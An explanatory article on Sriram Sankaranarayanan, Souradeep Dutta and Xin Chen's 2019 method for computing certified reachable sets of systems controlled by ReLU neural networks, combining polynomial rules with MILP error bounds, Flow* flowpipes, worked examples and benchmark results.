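# Sriram Sankaranarayanan's 2019 work on computing reachable sets of systems controlled by neural networks

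## Why is it hard to enclose every state that a neural-network-controlled system can reach?

Reachability analysis computes which states a system can reach from a given set of starting states. In 2019, Souradeep Dutta, Xin Chen and Sriram Sankaranarayanan published a way to do this for physical systems controlled by a neural network, such as a vehicle steered by a trained network rather than by a formula an engineer wrote. Their method computes a set and proves that it contains every state the system can be in during a given period.

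Sankaranarayanan is a professor of computer science at the University of Colorado Boulder, where he joined the faculty in 2009 and has chaired the department since July 2026. According to CU Boulder's profile *Sriram Sankaranarayanan*, he studies automatic reasoning about computers and the physical systems they control, with applications including artificial pancreas systems for type 1 diabetes. Dutta was also at Boulder in 2019, and Chen was at the University of Dayton. The method combines two tools that the three had helped to build: Flow*, which encloses the solutions of differential equations, and Sherlock, which bounds the outputs of neural networks.

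Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019) point out in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference* that engineers now obtain controllers by reinforcement learning and similar techniques, which guarantee nothing about how the controller and the physical system behave together. Most verification research at the time dealt with networks in isolation, checking whether inputs in one range always produce outputs in another. This is not enough for a controller, because each output changes the state of the system, which is the network's next input.

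### The system and what there is to prove

A neural feedback system has a physical part and a network. The physical part obeys a differential equation

dx/dt = f(x, u, w),

where x is the state (a list of numbers such as positions and speeds), u is the control input and w is a disturbance that may vary over time within known bounds. At regular instants the network takes the current state and returns a value for u, and the system holds that value constant until the next such instant. The period in between is the control step. The arrangement is still a current one: *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) uses it too.

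The reachable set at a given time contains every state the system can be in at that time, across all permitted starting states and disturbances. Simulation cannot establish this set because there are infinitely many starting states and only finitely many runs can be simulated. One can instead compute an over-approximation, a set that is guaranteed to contain the reachable set and is usually larger. If the over-approximation avoids all unsafe states for the whole period, so does the system. If the over-approximation lies entirely inside a target region at some time, the system is in that region at that time from every permitted starting state.

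An over-approximation that avoids the unsafe states proves the system safe, but one that overlaps them doesn't prove it unsafe, because the overlap may lie wholly in the surplus part, which no real trajectory enters. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, therefore allow only the verdicts PROVEN and UNKNOWN, and UNKNOWN does not indicate whether the system is unsafe. For the same reason, Dutta, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Demo Abstract*, the short paper that presented the extended Sherlock tool, look for a concrete faulty trajectory before they treat a violation as real. The difficulty is therefore in finding a small over-approximation, since even the set of all states is a valid one.

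In general, the reachable set cannot be computed exactly. Dutta and colleagues note that reachability is already undecidable for nonlinear differential equations, meaning that no algorithm answers every instance correctly, and adding a network cannot make it easier. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) proved in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that the problem is undecidable even when the physical part only passes the network's output on as the next state. Their network, with three inputs and three outputs, simulates a two-counter machine, a primitive computer whose halting no algorithm can decide. Their proof needs an unlimited number of steps, whereas the 2019 method always stops at a fixed time. With a fixed number of steps and a simple enough physical part, the reachable set can in principle be computed exactly as a finite collection of polyhedra (regions with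 flat faces). However, Dutta, Kushner and colleagues observe in *Sherlock* that the number of polyhedra can be exponential in the number of neurons.

### ReLU networks, intervals and Taylor models

The networks in the 2019 paper use the ReLU activation function, max(z, 0). Each neuron adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. This makes the whole network piecewise linear. For example, a network with two neurons might compute max(x, 0) − 2·max(x − 1, 0), which equals 0 when x is negative, x when x is between 0 and 1, and 2 − x when x is above 1. This function has three linear pieces, with kinks at 0 and 1, where a neuron switches on or off.

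The simplest way to compute with a set of numbers is to store its lower and upper bounds. Interval arithmetic applies each operation to the bounds, so [1, 2] + [3, 5] = [4, 7]. It never misses a possible value, but it can include many impossible ones. Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov (2005), in *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs*, give the example of x/(1 + x) for x between 1 and 2. The true range is [1/2, 2/3]. Interval arithmetic divides [1, 2] by [2, 3] and returns [1/3, 1], which is four times as wide. This happens because interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable as a separate variable, so x can be 1 in the numerator and 2 in the denominator. They call this the dependency problem.

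A Taylor model fixes much of this by enclosing a function on a box of inputs with a polynomial plus an interval. For x between −ln 2 and ln 2 (about ±0.69), Neher and colleagues enclose eˣ in 1 + x + x²/2 + [−0.112, 0.112]. The polynomial keeps x as a symbol, so later calculations can cancel one x against another, and only the small leftover interval is subject to the overestimation of interval arithmetic.

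The same idea, applied to a differential equation, gives a flowpipe, which is an over-approximation of all states reachable during a short span of time. For example, if dx/dt = −x and the starting value x₀ is anywhere between 1 and 1.1, every solution during the first 0.1 seconds lies in x₀(1 − t) + [0, 0.0055]. This expression covers all the starting values and all the instants in the span, and it preserves the link between each starting value and its end state. Flow* builds a chain of such expressions, each starting where the last one ended.

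### The direct combination

The obvious approach is to alternate between Flow*, which handles the differential equation, and a tool that bounds the network's output. At the start of each control step, the tool computes an interval that contains every output the network can give on the current set of states. Flow* then treats the input as an unknown constant in this interval and computes flowpipes up to the end of the control step. The process repeats for the next step.

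The first half of this is range analysis, and Sherlock began as a tool for it. Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the algorithm, and Dutta, Jha and colleagues, in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Feedforward Neural Networks*, developed it in 2018. One can write the search for the largest output as a mixed integer linear program (MILP), that is, as the optimisation of a linear quantity under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. Each neuron gets a variable t that is 0 or 1. If v is the neuron's weighted sum, z its output and M a number larger than any output that can occur, the constraints

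z ≥ v, z ≤ v + M·t, z ≥ 0, z ≤ M·(1 − t)

force z = v when t = 0 and z = 0 when t = 1, which is the ReLU function. Solvers for such programs take exponential time in the worst case, so Sherlock calls on them sparingly:

1. Pick an input and climb from it by gradient ascent, which is cheap, until the output stops rising. Within one linear piece of the network, an ordinary linear program finds the best step.
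2. Ask the MILP solver whether any permitted input gives an output higher than this by at least a chosen tolerance δ.
3. If one exists, climb again from there. If none exists, the current value plus δ is a proven upper bound.

Each round of the search raises the value by at least δ, so the search ends, and the result exceeds the true maximum by at most δ. The same procedure with the signs reversed gives the lower bound. The 2018 tests used networks with 100 to 6,845 neurons. On a single processor core, the alternating search was faster than a plain MILP solver on the six networks with more than 1,000 neurons in several layers. For one with 3,057 neurons, it took 1 hour 7 minutes, compared with 15 hours for the plain solver. On most of the smaller networks, the plain solver was as fast or faster.

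So the interval that goes into Flow* is close to the best possible one. The combination fails all the same, and a toy system that does not come from the paper is enough to show why. Let the state be a single number with

x(k+1) = x(k) + u, where u = −0.5x(k).

The controller halves the state x at every step. Suppose we know only that x lies between −r and r. Then u lies between −0.5r and 0.5r, and this range is exact. But if we add the two intervals as though x and u were unrelated, the bound on the next state is 1.5r. After ten steps the bound is about 58 times the original, although the state itself has shrunk about a thousandfold. The bound grows because the intervals don't record how u depends on x, so the calculation includes cases in which x is at the top of its range and the controller pushes it further up, which this controller never does.

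If we instead keep u as an approximate expression in x, with an error of up to 0.01 either way, the next state is x − 0.5x plus the error. Each step then takes the bound from r to 0.5r + 0.01. The bound settles at 0.02, so an approximate formula for the controller gives a much tighter enclosure here than an exact range does.

Cutting the starting set into smaller pieces only delays the problem. The bound on each piece still grows by a factor of 1.5 per step, so halving the width of the pieces gains fewer than two steps, and with four state variables each halving turns one box into sixteen. The interval approach can still work for some systems. If the physical part were x(k+1) = 0.4x(k) + u with the same controller, the bound from unrelated intervals would shrink to 0.9 times its size at each step. The approach fails when the system depends on the controller for its stability, and the controllers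 in the 2019 tests were meant to stabilise their systems.

### Lost dependency and wrapping

Dutta and colleagues attribute the failure as a whole to the "wrapping effect". In its narrower sense, the term refers only to the error caused by a mismatch between the shape of a set and the shape of the box that encloses it. Neher and colleagues illustrate this with a square that a function rotates by 45 degrees. The smallest upright box around the rotated square has twice its area. Rotating that box and boxing it again doubles the area again, so after eight rotations the true square is back where it started, but the enclosure is 256 times too large. The toy system above has no such mismatch, since an interval on a line fits exactly, so all of its growth comes from the lost connection between x and u.

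The broad usage has precedent. Makino and Berz, in *Taylor Model Based Verified Integration for the Volterra Equations*, call wrapping "a particular form of the dependency problem", because a box around the rotated square also fails to record how its two coordinates depend on the same starting point. In a system with several state variables, each kind of error increases the other. Still, the narrow distinction is useful for understanding the 2019 method, because Flow* already controlled wrapping well inside each control step. The precision was lost between Flow* and the network analysis, which took in a polynomial description of the states and returned only two numbers. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) finds the same weakness in other methods that chain separate tools.

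### The TORA example

The paper's motivating case is TORA, a standard test problem in which a motor turns a mass mounted on an oscillating cart. Its equations are

dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₁ + 0.1 sin(x₃), dx₃/dt = x₄, dx₄/dt = u.

The first two variables describe the oscillation of the cart, x₃ is the angle of the mass and x₄ is the rate at which it changes. A network with 300 neurons in three hidden layers sets u once per second and is meant to bring all four variables to zero. The starting box is 0.01 wide in every direction: x₁ from 0.6 to 0.61, x₂ from −0.7 to −0.69, x₃ from −0.4 to −0.39 and x₄ from 0.59 to 0.6.

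Dutta and colleagues tried to enclose the states reachable from this box over 20 seconds. The interval approach, which used Flow* and Sherlock, got through 2 control steps before the error grew too large for Flow* to continue. The new method got past 20 and gave a tight enclosure.

The early collapse is unsurprising given the equations. If range analysis returns an interval of width d for u, holding u at an unknown value in that interval for one second adds d to the width of x₄ and d/2 to the width of x₃. The next range analysis starts from this wider box and returns a wider interval. In the equations for x₃ and x₄, only u can bring the values back together, and the calculation does not track how u depends on the state.

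This is one controller and one very small box, so by itself it shows only that the gap between the approaches can be large. But the direct combination worked on none of the paper's benchmarks. The comparison is fair in that both approaches use the same two tools and differ in what passes between those tools.

### One mode for each linear region

One could also keep u tied to the state without approximating the network. A ReLU network is an exact linear formula on each of its linear regions, so the neural feedback system could be translated into a hybrid automaton, a model that switches between modes, each with its own equations. Each linear region would become a mode, and existing tools for hybrid automata could then be applied.

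Enclosing every reachable state is hard because the network can have so many modes, or patterns of on and off neurons. The 300 neurons in TORA's controller allow up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Real networks have far fewer, and *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) reports that the count is typically small both before and during training. An algorithm can also avoid listing every mode by creating each one only when the computation reaches it.

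But whenever the current set of states straddles several linear regions, the analysis has to cut it along their boundaries and follow each part separately. If every part straddled three regions at every control step, 20 steps would produce about 3.5 billion parts. Cutting also loses precision, because the intersection of a flowpipe with a flat boundary is generally not a Taylor model, so the tool has to enclose it in one. Dutta and colleagues avoid the cuts by fitting a single polynomial across all the linear regions that the current set touches and adding an error interval wide enough to cover the difference between the polynomial and the network's output.

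## How is the network replaced by a polynomial with a guaranteed error bound?

At each control step, the method needs a substitute for the network that is valid on the current set of states. It starts from the network, which computes some function F, a box D that contains the current states, and a degree k. It has to find a polynomial p of degree at most k and an interval I such that

F(x) ∈ p(x) + I for every x in D.

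Dutta and colleagues call the polynomial and its error bound together a polynomial rule. It has the same form as a Taylor model, so Flow* can calculate with it directly. A network with several outputs needs one rule for each output. Each rule is valid for only one control step, because the states have moved to a different box by the end of the step.

Least-squares regression produces the polynomial p. A second algorithm approximates p by a piecewise linear model, and a mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver then bounds the difference between that model and the network. The regression itself doesn't guarantee an error bound, but the other two steps establish one for whatever polynomial it produces.

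### Older rules

The term "rule" comes from research that aimed to make trained networks understandable to people. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun trained a network to model a robot arm mounted on a table and extracted if-then rules about which joint angles keep the arm clear of the table. One rule classifies a configuration as safe if the second angle is at most 90.5° and the third is at most 27.3°, regardless of the other three angles. It covers 17.1% of all configurations.

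The 2019 rules combine a polynomial with a proven error interval. Dutta and colleagues describe most earlier rules as Boolean implications that hold only approximately. *Extracting Propositions from Trained Neural Networks* fits this description, since it approximates the units of a network by Boolean functions. Thrun's work is an exception, because he grew each rule outwards from a single configuration and kept an enlargement only if linear programming proved that the rule still held. *Discovery of a Set of Nominally Conditioned Polynomials* had already used polynomials as rules, each applying under a condition on categorical variables, and found them in data with a learning method.

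If-then rules would not have helped Flow*, because a rule of the form "if the state is in this box, the control input is in this interval" is range analysis, which had already failed.

### Fitting the polynomial

The tool samples points x₁, …, x_K from D, runs the network on each to get outputs y₁, …, y_K, and chooses the coefficients of p to minimise

Σ (yᵢ − p(xᵢ))².

Finding the coefficients of p is a standard linear least-squares problem because p is linear in its coefficients, even though it is nonlinear in x. A degree-2 polynomial in four state variables has 15 coefficients.

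Regression takes account of the whole box D, while a Taylor polynomial at the centre of D depends only on the network near that point. A ReLU network is linear around almost every point, so its Taylor polynomial there is just the local linear piece, however high the degree. For max(x, 0), the Taylor polynomial at x = 0.1 is x, which is wrong by 1 at x = −1. Xie and Alanwar find a related limit for functions that do have useful Taylor series. Beyond a certain width of the input set, no Taylor degree gives a certificate, whereas Chebyshev polynomials fitted to the whole set have no such width limit.

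Plain least squares often produced large coefficients, which slowed the later error computation. One likely reason is that higher powers of x are close to straight lines on a small box. For x between 0.6 and 0.61, x² differs from the line 1.21x − 0.366 by at most 0.000025. Regression can therefore add 100 times this difference to p, which makes the coefficients large but changes p's values by at most 0.0025. To counter this, Dutta and colleagues use ridge regression, which adds a penalty γ·Σc² to the quantity being minimised, where the c are the coefficients and γ sets the weight. They also fit one degree at a time, starting with a linear function, then fitting a purely quadratic one to its remaining errors, and so on until the largest error at the samples is within tolerance. In the benchmark tests they used degree 2 throughout.

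A good fit at the samples proves nothing about the points in between. Consider this network of three neurons:

1000·[max(x, 0) − 2·max(x − 0.001, 0) + max(x − 0.002, 0)].

A network's output could be zero except between x = 0 and x = 0.002, where it rises to 1 and falls back. If the samples are taken at x = 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on, the network outputs 0 at all of them. The regression then returns the polynomial p = 0, which has no error at any sample, although its true error reaches 1.

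Bemporad (2026) points out in *Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds* that a small average error does not imply a small worst-case error. Bemporad's method searches for the input with the largest error, adds it to the samples and fits again. The resulting bound is valid if the search finds the true maximum. If the functions have bounded slopes, a long enough search plus an added margin also gives a valid bound. The 2019 method does not improve its fit this way, but its error bound comes from a solver that accounts for every input in D.

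### The direct problem

The remaining task is to find an interval that contains F(x) − p(x) for every x in D. Sherlock's earlier MILP encoding of the network, used for range analysis, cannot be adapted just by subtracting p from the objective, because p is not linear.

As Dutta and colleagues explained in 2018, a MILP solver first lets each 0-or-1 variable take any value between 0 and 1. This gives a linear program, which is comparatively easy to solve exactly and whose maximum is an upper bound on the true maximum. If a variable is fractional in the solution, the solver can split the problem into two cases, with the variable set to 0 in one and 1 in the other. It drops any case whose upper bound is no higher than the value of the best solution found so far.

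With a nonlinear p in the objective, the relaxed problem can have many local maxima, and a local maximum is not an upper bound. The solver therefore has to subdivide the ranges of the ordinary variables as well as the 0-or-1 variables. Dutta and colleagues judged the resulting mixed integer nonlinear problem far too large for the solvers of the time, even for tiny networks, but they give no timings.

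The direct route is more plausible today than in 2019, at least for small networks, because solvers have improved. Version 9.0 of Gurobi, the solver Sherlock uses for MILPs, added non-convex quadratic optimisation, which covers the direct problem when p has degree 2. Gurobi 11 solves general mixed integer nonlinear problems to global optimality, and it is 5.8 times as fast as version 10 on hard non-convex problems with quadratic constraints. Larger networks are still an obstacle. Lastruccio, Schulte and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks*, describe optimisation over deep and large ReLU networks as computationally challenging even in its linear form.

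### Replacing the polynomial by tangents

Dutta and colleagues avoid the nonlinear problem by placing a piecewise linear model f between the polynomial and the network. Each piece of f is valid on its own box, and f stays within a chosen tolerance ε of p everywhere in D. The algorithm builds f one piece at a time:

1. Pick a point s in the part of D that no box covers yet. Take the tangent to p at s, which is the linear function with the same value and slopes as p at that point.
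2. Place a small box around s, with sides of a preset minimum width h, and compute an interval that contains the gap between p and the tangent on this box. If this interval does not fit inside [−ε, ε], report failure.
3. Try to move the faces of the box outwards, one at a time, by h. Accept a move if the larger box stays in the uncovered part of D and the interval for the gap still fits inside [−ε, ε]. Otherwise, never try that face again.
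4. When no face can move any further, store the box with its tangent. Go back to step 1 unless the boxes now cover D.

A box must stop growing, because each attempt either enlarges it or rules out further growth at one of its 2n faces, where n is the number of inputs, and the box cannot extend beyond D. The whole procedure must also end, because all corners lie on a grid with spacing h, so each stored box uses up at least one of finitely many grid cells. The result is sound because every stored box has passed the check in step 2 or 3, and the computed interval contains every possible value of the gap. The gap is therefore at most ε throughout each box.

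Step 2 cannot fail if h is small enough. Let m be the largest absolute eigenvalue, anywhere in D, of the matrix of second derivatives of p. In other words, m is the strongest curvature of p in any direction. Since the tangent matches p in value and slope at s, Taylor's theorem limits the gap at a distance r from s to m·r²/2. No two points of a box with sides h are more than h·√n apart, so the gap on the first box is at most m·n·h²/2. This is within the tolerance if

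h ≤ √(2ε/(m·n)).

The condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. Because s is at the centre of the first box, every point of the box is within half the diagonal of s, so the same argument would allow sides twice as long.

The proof assumes that the tool bounds the gap from the curvature, but Dutta and colleagues found this cumbersome to implement. Their tool instead uses affine arithmetic, a refinement of interval arithmetic that tracks linear dependencies between quantities. If the first box fails this check, the tool raises ε until the box passes. The pieces already built remain valid because they meet a stricter tolerance, but the final error interval has to allow for the larger ε. A poor choice of h therefore makes the error bound less precise but does not invalidate it.

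The number of boxes is a more serious problem. With ten boxes along each axis, six state variables would require a million. But a term of degree 2 involves at most two variables, so a quadratic polynomial in six variables splits into 15 parts, one for each pair. The tool builds a separate piecewise linear model for each part and adds them up. With J parts, each has to meet a tolerance of ε/J to keep the total within ε. If the curvature stays the same, a tolerance 15 times smaller requires boxes narrower by a factor of √15, or about 4. Each part then needs about 1,500 boxes, for a total of 22,500 instead of a million.

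These figures are pessimistic because many coefficients of p may be close to zero. In the paper's ten main benchmarks, the largest number of linear pieces in any control step ranged from 4 to 156. The count depends on the curvature of p and the size of D, not on the number of neurons in the network. For the TORA controller, which has 300 neurons, the maximum was 86.

### Bounding the difference

Both the network and f are now piecewise linear, so a MILP can represent the two together. The network's part uses a 0-or-1 variable for each neuron, as in range analysis. For f, each piece j gets a variable lⱼ that is 1 if the piece is in use and 0 otherwise. Suppose piece j is the function cⱼ·x + dⱼ on the box from aⱼ to bⱼ, the whole of D runs from a_D to b_D, and z is the value of f. The constraints are

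l₁ + l₂ + … = 1,

aⱼ·lⱼ + a_D·(1 − lⱼ) ≤ x ≤ bⱼ·lⱼ + b_D·(1 − lⱼ),

cⱼ·x + dⱼ − 2M·(1 − lⱼ) ≤ z ≤ cⱼ·x + dⱼ + 2M·(1 − lⱼ).

Exactly one piece is in use. If it is piece j, the second line confines x to that piece's box and the third forces z = cⱼ·x + dⱼ. For every other piece, the second line only requires x to lie in D, and the third has no effect. This is because M is large enough that f and every linear piece stay between −M and M on D, so no two of these values differ by more than 2M.

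Where two boxes touch, the constraints allow either tangent. Both are within ε of p there, so the bound below still holds.

The solver now finds the minimum a and the maximum b of F(x) − f(x) over D. (The paper prints the difference the other way round, as f minus F, so its two results have to change sign and swap places.) Since

F − p = (F − f) + (f − p)

and f − p lies between −ε and ε, the error interval is

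I = [a − ε, b + ε].

The interval I extends at most 2ε further than necessary at each end, provided that the solver finds a and b exactly. For the upper end, let b* be the exact maximum of F − p. Since f is never more than ε below p, F − f never exceeds b* + ε. Hence b is at most b* + ε, and the upper end of I is at most b* + 2ε. The same argument applies to the lower end. Sherlock, which alternates local search and MILP, can overshoot by its own tolerance δ, widening I by up to δ more at each end.

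A smaller ε makes I tighter but requires more pieces. For parts with two variables, halving ε roughly doubles the number of boxes. Reducing ε further helps little once it is well below the error of the fit, because I can never be narrower than the exact error interval.

Regression and tangents together took less than 9% of the running time on each of the ten benchmarks. The MILP step took anywhere from under 1% to 93%, and Flow* took most of the rest. One reason the MILP step can be slow is the constant M in the encoding of the neurons. For a neuron with weighted sum −1, the true output is 0. If the solver allows fractional variables, the constraints permit an output of up to 4.5 when M = 10, and up to 49.5 when M = 100. Large constants make the solver's upper bounds loose, so it has to examine more cases. Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *An analysis of optimization problems involving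 ReLU neural networks*, note that these constants grow exponentially with the number of layers.

The tangents are needed only because p is curved. *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (2021) compares a ReLU network with a control law that is already piecewise linear, so mixed-integer optimisation gives the exact worst-case error and no tolerance needs to be added.

### An example with one neuron

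A small example, which does not come from the paper, shows all the steps. Let the network be the single neuron F(x) = max(x, 0), let D be the interval [−1, 1], and let the degree be 2. With many evenly spaced samples, least squares gives very nearly

p(x) = 3/32 + x/2 + (15/32)·x².

Since max(x, 0) = x/2 + |x|/2, the error is

F(x) − p(x) = |x|/2 − 3/32 − (15/32)·x².

The error is lowest at x = 0, where it equals −3/32, and highest at x = ±8/15, where it equals 2/15 − 3/32. The exact error interval is therefore about [−0.094, 0.040].

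Let ε = 0.01. The tangent at s lies below p by (15/32)·(x − s)², which is at most 0.01 when x is within 0.146 of s. A box can therefore be up to 0.292 wide, although the formula for h, with m = 15/16 and n = 1, guarantees only 0.146. Suppose the grid is very fine and the algorithm always picks the middle of an uncovered stretch. It starts at s = 0 and covers −0.146 to 0.146. On the right, it next picks 0.573 and covers 0.427 to 0.719. The two stretches left on that side are each 0.281 wide, so one box covers each. The left side is the mirror image, so seven pieces suffice.

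The MILP has one 0-or-1 variable for the neuron and seven for the pieces. All the tangents lie below p, by at most 0.01, so F − f is between −0.094 and 0.050. Adding the tolerance at both ends gives a certified interval that lies within [−0.104, 0.060]. For the seven boxes above, the certified interval is about [−0.104, 0.054], which is 0.158 wide, compared with 0.133 for the exact error interval. Range analysis would return [0, 1] for this neuron.

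The choice of polynomial also affects the width of I, which depends on the extreme errors, whereas least squares minimises the sum of squared errors. The quadratic that minimises the width, 1/16 + x/2 + x²/2, has an exact error interval 0.125 wide, and the least-squares interval is only slightly wider. Fitting degree by degree widens the interval much more. The linear fit is 1/4 + x/2, and the best purely quadratic correction is (5/24)·x². The smaller coefficient allows wider boxes, but the exact error interval grows to [−0.25, 0.042], more than twice as wide as before.

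Shrinking D reduces the error less than it would for a smooth function. The function max(x, 0) has the same shape at every scale, so halving D to [−½, ½] exactly halves the least-squares error. For a smooth function, halving D typically reduces the error of a quadratic fit about eightfold. But if D lies entirely on one side of the kink, the neuron is linear there and the fit is exact.

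## How are the reachable sets computed, and what did the tests show?

A polynomial rule is valid for only one control step, so the method has to find a new one each time the system consults the network. Dutta and colleagues begin with the box of permitted starting states and go through four steps in every control step:

1. Enclose the current states in a Taylor model.
2. Find a polynomial q and an error interval J such that the network's output is in q(x) + J for every state x in this enclosure.
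3. Substitute the Taylor model of the states into q and add J. This gives a Taylor model of the control input u.
4. Put this u into the differential equation and let Flow* compute a chain of flowpipes up to the end of the control step. The last one supplies the enclosure for the next control step.

### How the control stays tied to the state

The main difference from the direct combination is in step 3. Flow* represents each state variable as a polynomial in symbols that stand for the unknown starting state. After the substitution, u is a polynomial in the same symbols, so Flow* can cancel a change in the state against the controller's response to it. Flow* treats only the error interval J as an independent unknown.

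The substitution requires adding and multiplying Taylor models. To add two of them, one adds the polynomials and the intervals. Multiplication is harder because the product of two polynomials p₁ and p₂ may exceed the highest degree k that the tool keeps. Chen, Sankaranarayanan and Ábrahám (2015), in *Flow\* 1.2*, collect the terms above degree k in a polynomial r and give the product of p₁ + I₁ and p₂ + I₂ as

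(p₁p₂ − r) + [I₁·B(p₂) + I₂·B(p₁) + I₁·I₂ + B(r)],

where B(p) is an interval that contains every value of p. Truncation makes the interval wider, but the result still contains every possible product.

For step 4, Flow* divides the control step into shorter time steps. In each one it computes a Taylor expansion of the solution and guesses an interval for the remainder. It then tests the guess with the Picard operator, which turns a candidate solution g into

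x₀ + ∫₀ᵗ f(g(x₀, s), s) ds.

The true solution is the function that this operator leaves unchanged. If the operator maps the guessed Taylor model into itself and is contractive there, the true solution lies inside that model.

In the earlier example, dx/dt = −x, suppose x₀ is between 1 and 1.1 and the time step is 0.1 seconds. The polynomial is x₀(1 − t), and the guess for the remainder is [−0.001, 0.006]. The operator returns the same polynomial plus x₀t²/2, which is between 0 and 0.0055, minus the integral of the old remainder, which is between −0.0001 and 0.0006. The new remainder is therefore in [−0.0006, 0.0056], which fits inside the guess and proves the enclosure. A guess of [0, 0.001] would fail, and Flow* would need a wider guess or a shorter time step. For a nonlinear equation and a very wide set of states, Flow* may find no guess that passes, and then the computation stops.

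This scheme is still in use. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (2026) describes it and proves completeness results for a framework that checks such computations, including those with the preconditioned Taylor models that Flow* uses to obtain tight enclosures.

 The proofs in *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (2026) also cover chains of enclosures over many time steps, which is what a control loop requires.

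Errors still accumulate, because each time step carries over the intervals from previous ones. The 2019 tests limited this with a technique from *Decomposed Reachability Analysis for Nonlinear Systems* (Chen and Sankaranarayanan, 2016). Flow* keeps up to 200 earlier error intervals as symbols, multiplies together the linear maps that later steps apply to them, and only then evaluates each interval. For the rotating square, this means combining the eight turns into one full turn before drawing a box, so the box fits the square exactly.

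### TORA from a wider starting box

For the benchmark tests, Dutta and colleagues started the TORA system from a box 0.1 wide in every direction, ten times as wide as in their motivating example. The box has x₁ from 0.6 to 0.7, x₂ from −0.7 to −0.6, x₃ from −0.4 to −0.3 and x₄ from 0.5 to 0.6. Regression on this box gave

p = 0.62 + 1.01x₁ + 0.54x₂ − 0.69x₃ − 2.1x₄ + ten quadratic terms.

The largest quadratic coefficient is 0.00071, and the ten quadratic terms together contribute at most about 0.001 on this box. The network's output differs from p by at most 0.0178. With this rule, Flow* enclosed the states after 0.1 seconds in a box with x₁ from 0.53 to 0.63, x₂ from −0.77 to −0.66, x₃ from −0.35 to −0.24 and x₄ from 0.49 to 0.6.

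The interval for x₄ is easy to check by hand. Since dx₄/dt = u and u is constant during the control step, the new value of x₄ is x₄ + 0.1u. Substituting the rule, without its quadratic terms, gives

0.062 + 0.101x₁ + 0.054x₂ − 0.069x₃ + 0.79x₄ ± 0.0018.

Each variable has a range of width 0.1, so the width of the result is 0.1 × (0.101 + 0.054 + 0.069 + 0.79) + 0.0036, or about 0.105. If we instead keep only the interval of possible control inputs, the same rule gives an interval about 0.47 wide. An unknown input from this interval, held for 0.1 seconds, adds 0.047 to the original width of x₄, for a total of 0.147. When we keep the rule, the width grows by only 0.005.

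The gap matters more over the full control step, which lasts one second in this system. By the end of the step, x₄ has become x₄ + u, and its width is about 0.37 with the rule and 0.57 with an independent interval. The angle x₃ has become x₃ + x₄ + u/2. The rule contributes −1.05x₄ to this sum, which almost cancels x₄, so the width is about 0.17, compared with 0.43 for the independent interval. The next rule must cover the resulting box, and the polynomial usually fits less well on a wider box. Even with the rules, the largest error bound in the 20 control steps was 0.068, nearly four times the initial one.

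### The benchmark tests

The full set of tests covered ten systems with 2 to 4 state variables and a quadrotor with 17. Dutta and colleagues took the equations from earlier work on control and trained the networks themselves with model predictive control. A model predictive controller plans the next several inputs by optimisation, applies the first one, then plans again from the new state. A trained network avoids this repeated optimisation. Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2019) write in *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* that the networks for systems 7 and 10 were trained on demonstrations from a model predictive controller.

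The paper tabulates ten tests, all of which used rules of degree 2 and ran on a MacBook Pro with a 2.7 GHz processor and 16 GB of memory. The table in this report gives six of them. System 9 is TORA and system 10 is a simple model of a car. The error bound listed is the largest in any control step, and the last two columns give the shares of the running time taken by bounding the error with Sherlock and by Flow*.

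| System | State variables | Neurons (layers) | Sides of starting box | Control steps | Error bound | Time (s) | Sherlock | Flow* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 56 (5) | 0.4 | 30 × 0.2 s | 0.66 | 6.5 | 14% | 81% |
| 5 | 3 | 156 (6) | 0.1 | 50 × 0.2 s | 0.000068 | 19.5 | 44.7% | 50.6% |
| 7 | 3 | 500 (2) | 0.1 | 20 × 0.5 s | 0.012 | 57.4 | 93% | 5% |
| 8 | 4 | 106 (5) | 0.1 | 25 × 0.2 s | 0.06 | 13.1 | 13.3% | 75.3% |
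| 9 | 4 | 300 (3) | 0.1 | 20 × 1 s | 0.068 | 36.7 | 80% | 16.1% |
| 10 | 4 | 500 (1) | 0.05 and 0.01 | 50 × 0.2 s | 0.02 | 1,081 | 0.85% | 98.3% |

The direct combination of Flow* and Sherlock failed on all ten systems. Dutta and colleagues report the number of control steps it completed for only one example, the narrow-box TORA. The failure is strong evidence that intervals alone are inadequate for controllers like these. It is weaker evidence about the range of problems the new method can handle, because Dutta and colleagues report only one starting box for each system except TORA and designed every controller to stabilise its system.

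The number of neurons does not reliably predict the running time. Systems 7 and 10 both have networks with 500 neurons, but Sherlock took about 2.7 seconds per control step for system 7 and less than 0.2 seconds for system 10. System 10, a car, was faster even though it has two control inputs and so needs two rules per step. System 7's network has a second layer and its starting box is wider, and both tend to make the optimisation harder.

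System 10 was slow because of its differential equation. Dutta and colleagues used Taylor models of order 30 for it, compared with 4 or 5 for the other systems. A full polynomial of degree 30 in four variables has 46,376 coefficients, while one of degree 4 has 70. They also used short time steps of 0.01 seconds, so Flow* computed 1,000 flowpipes, and each took about a second. For TORA, it computed 200, and each took about 0.03 seconds.

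The computation sometimes succeeded despite a large error bound. In system 1, the control input directly sets the rate of change of x₂. An error of 0.66 in either direction, held for 0.2 seconds, can add 0.26 to the width of x₂, which is more than half the width of the starting box. The computation still completed all 30 control steps, probably because the controller pulls the states together quickly enough to offset the added error, as in the toy system where the bound settled at 0.02.

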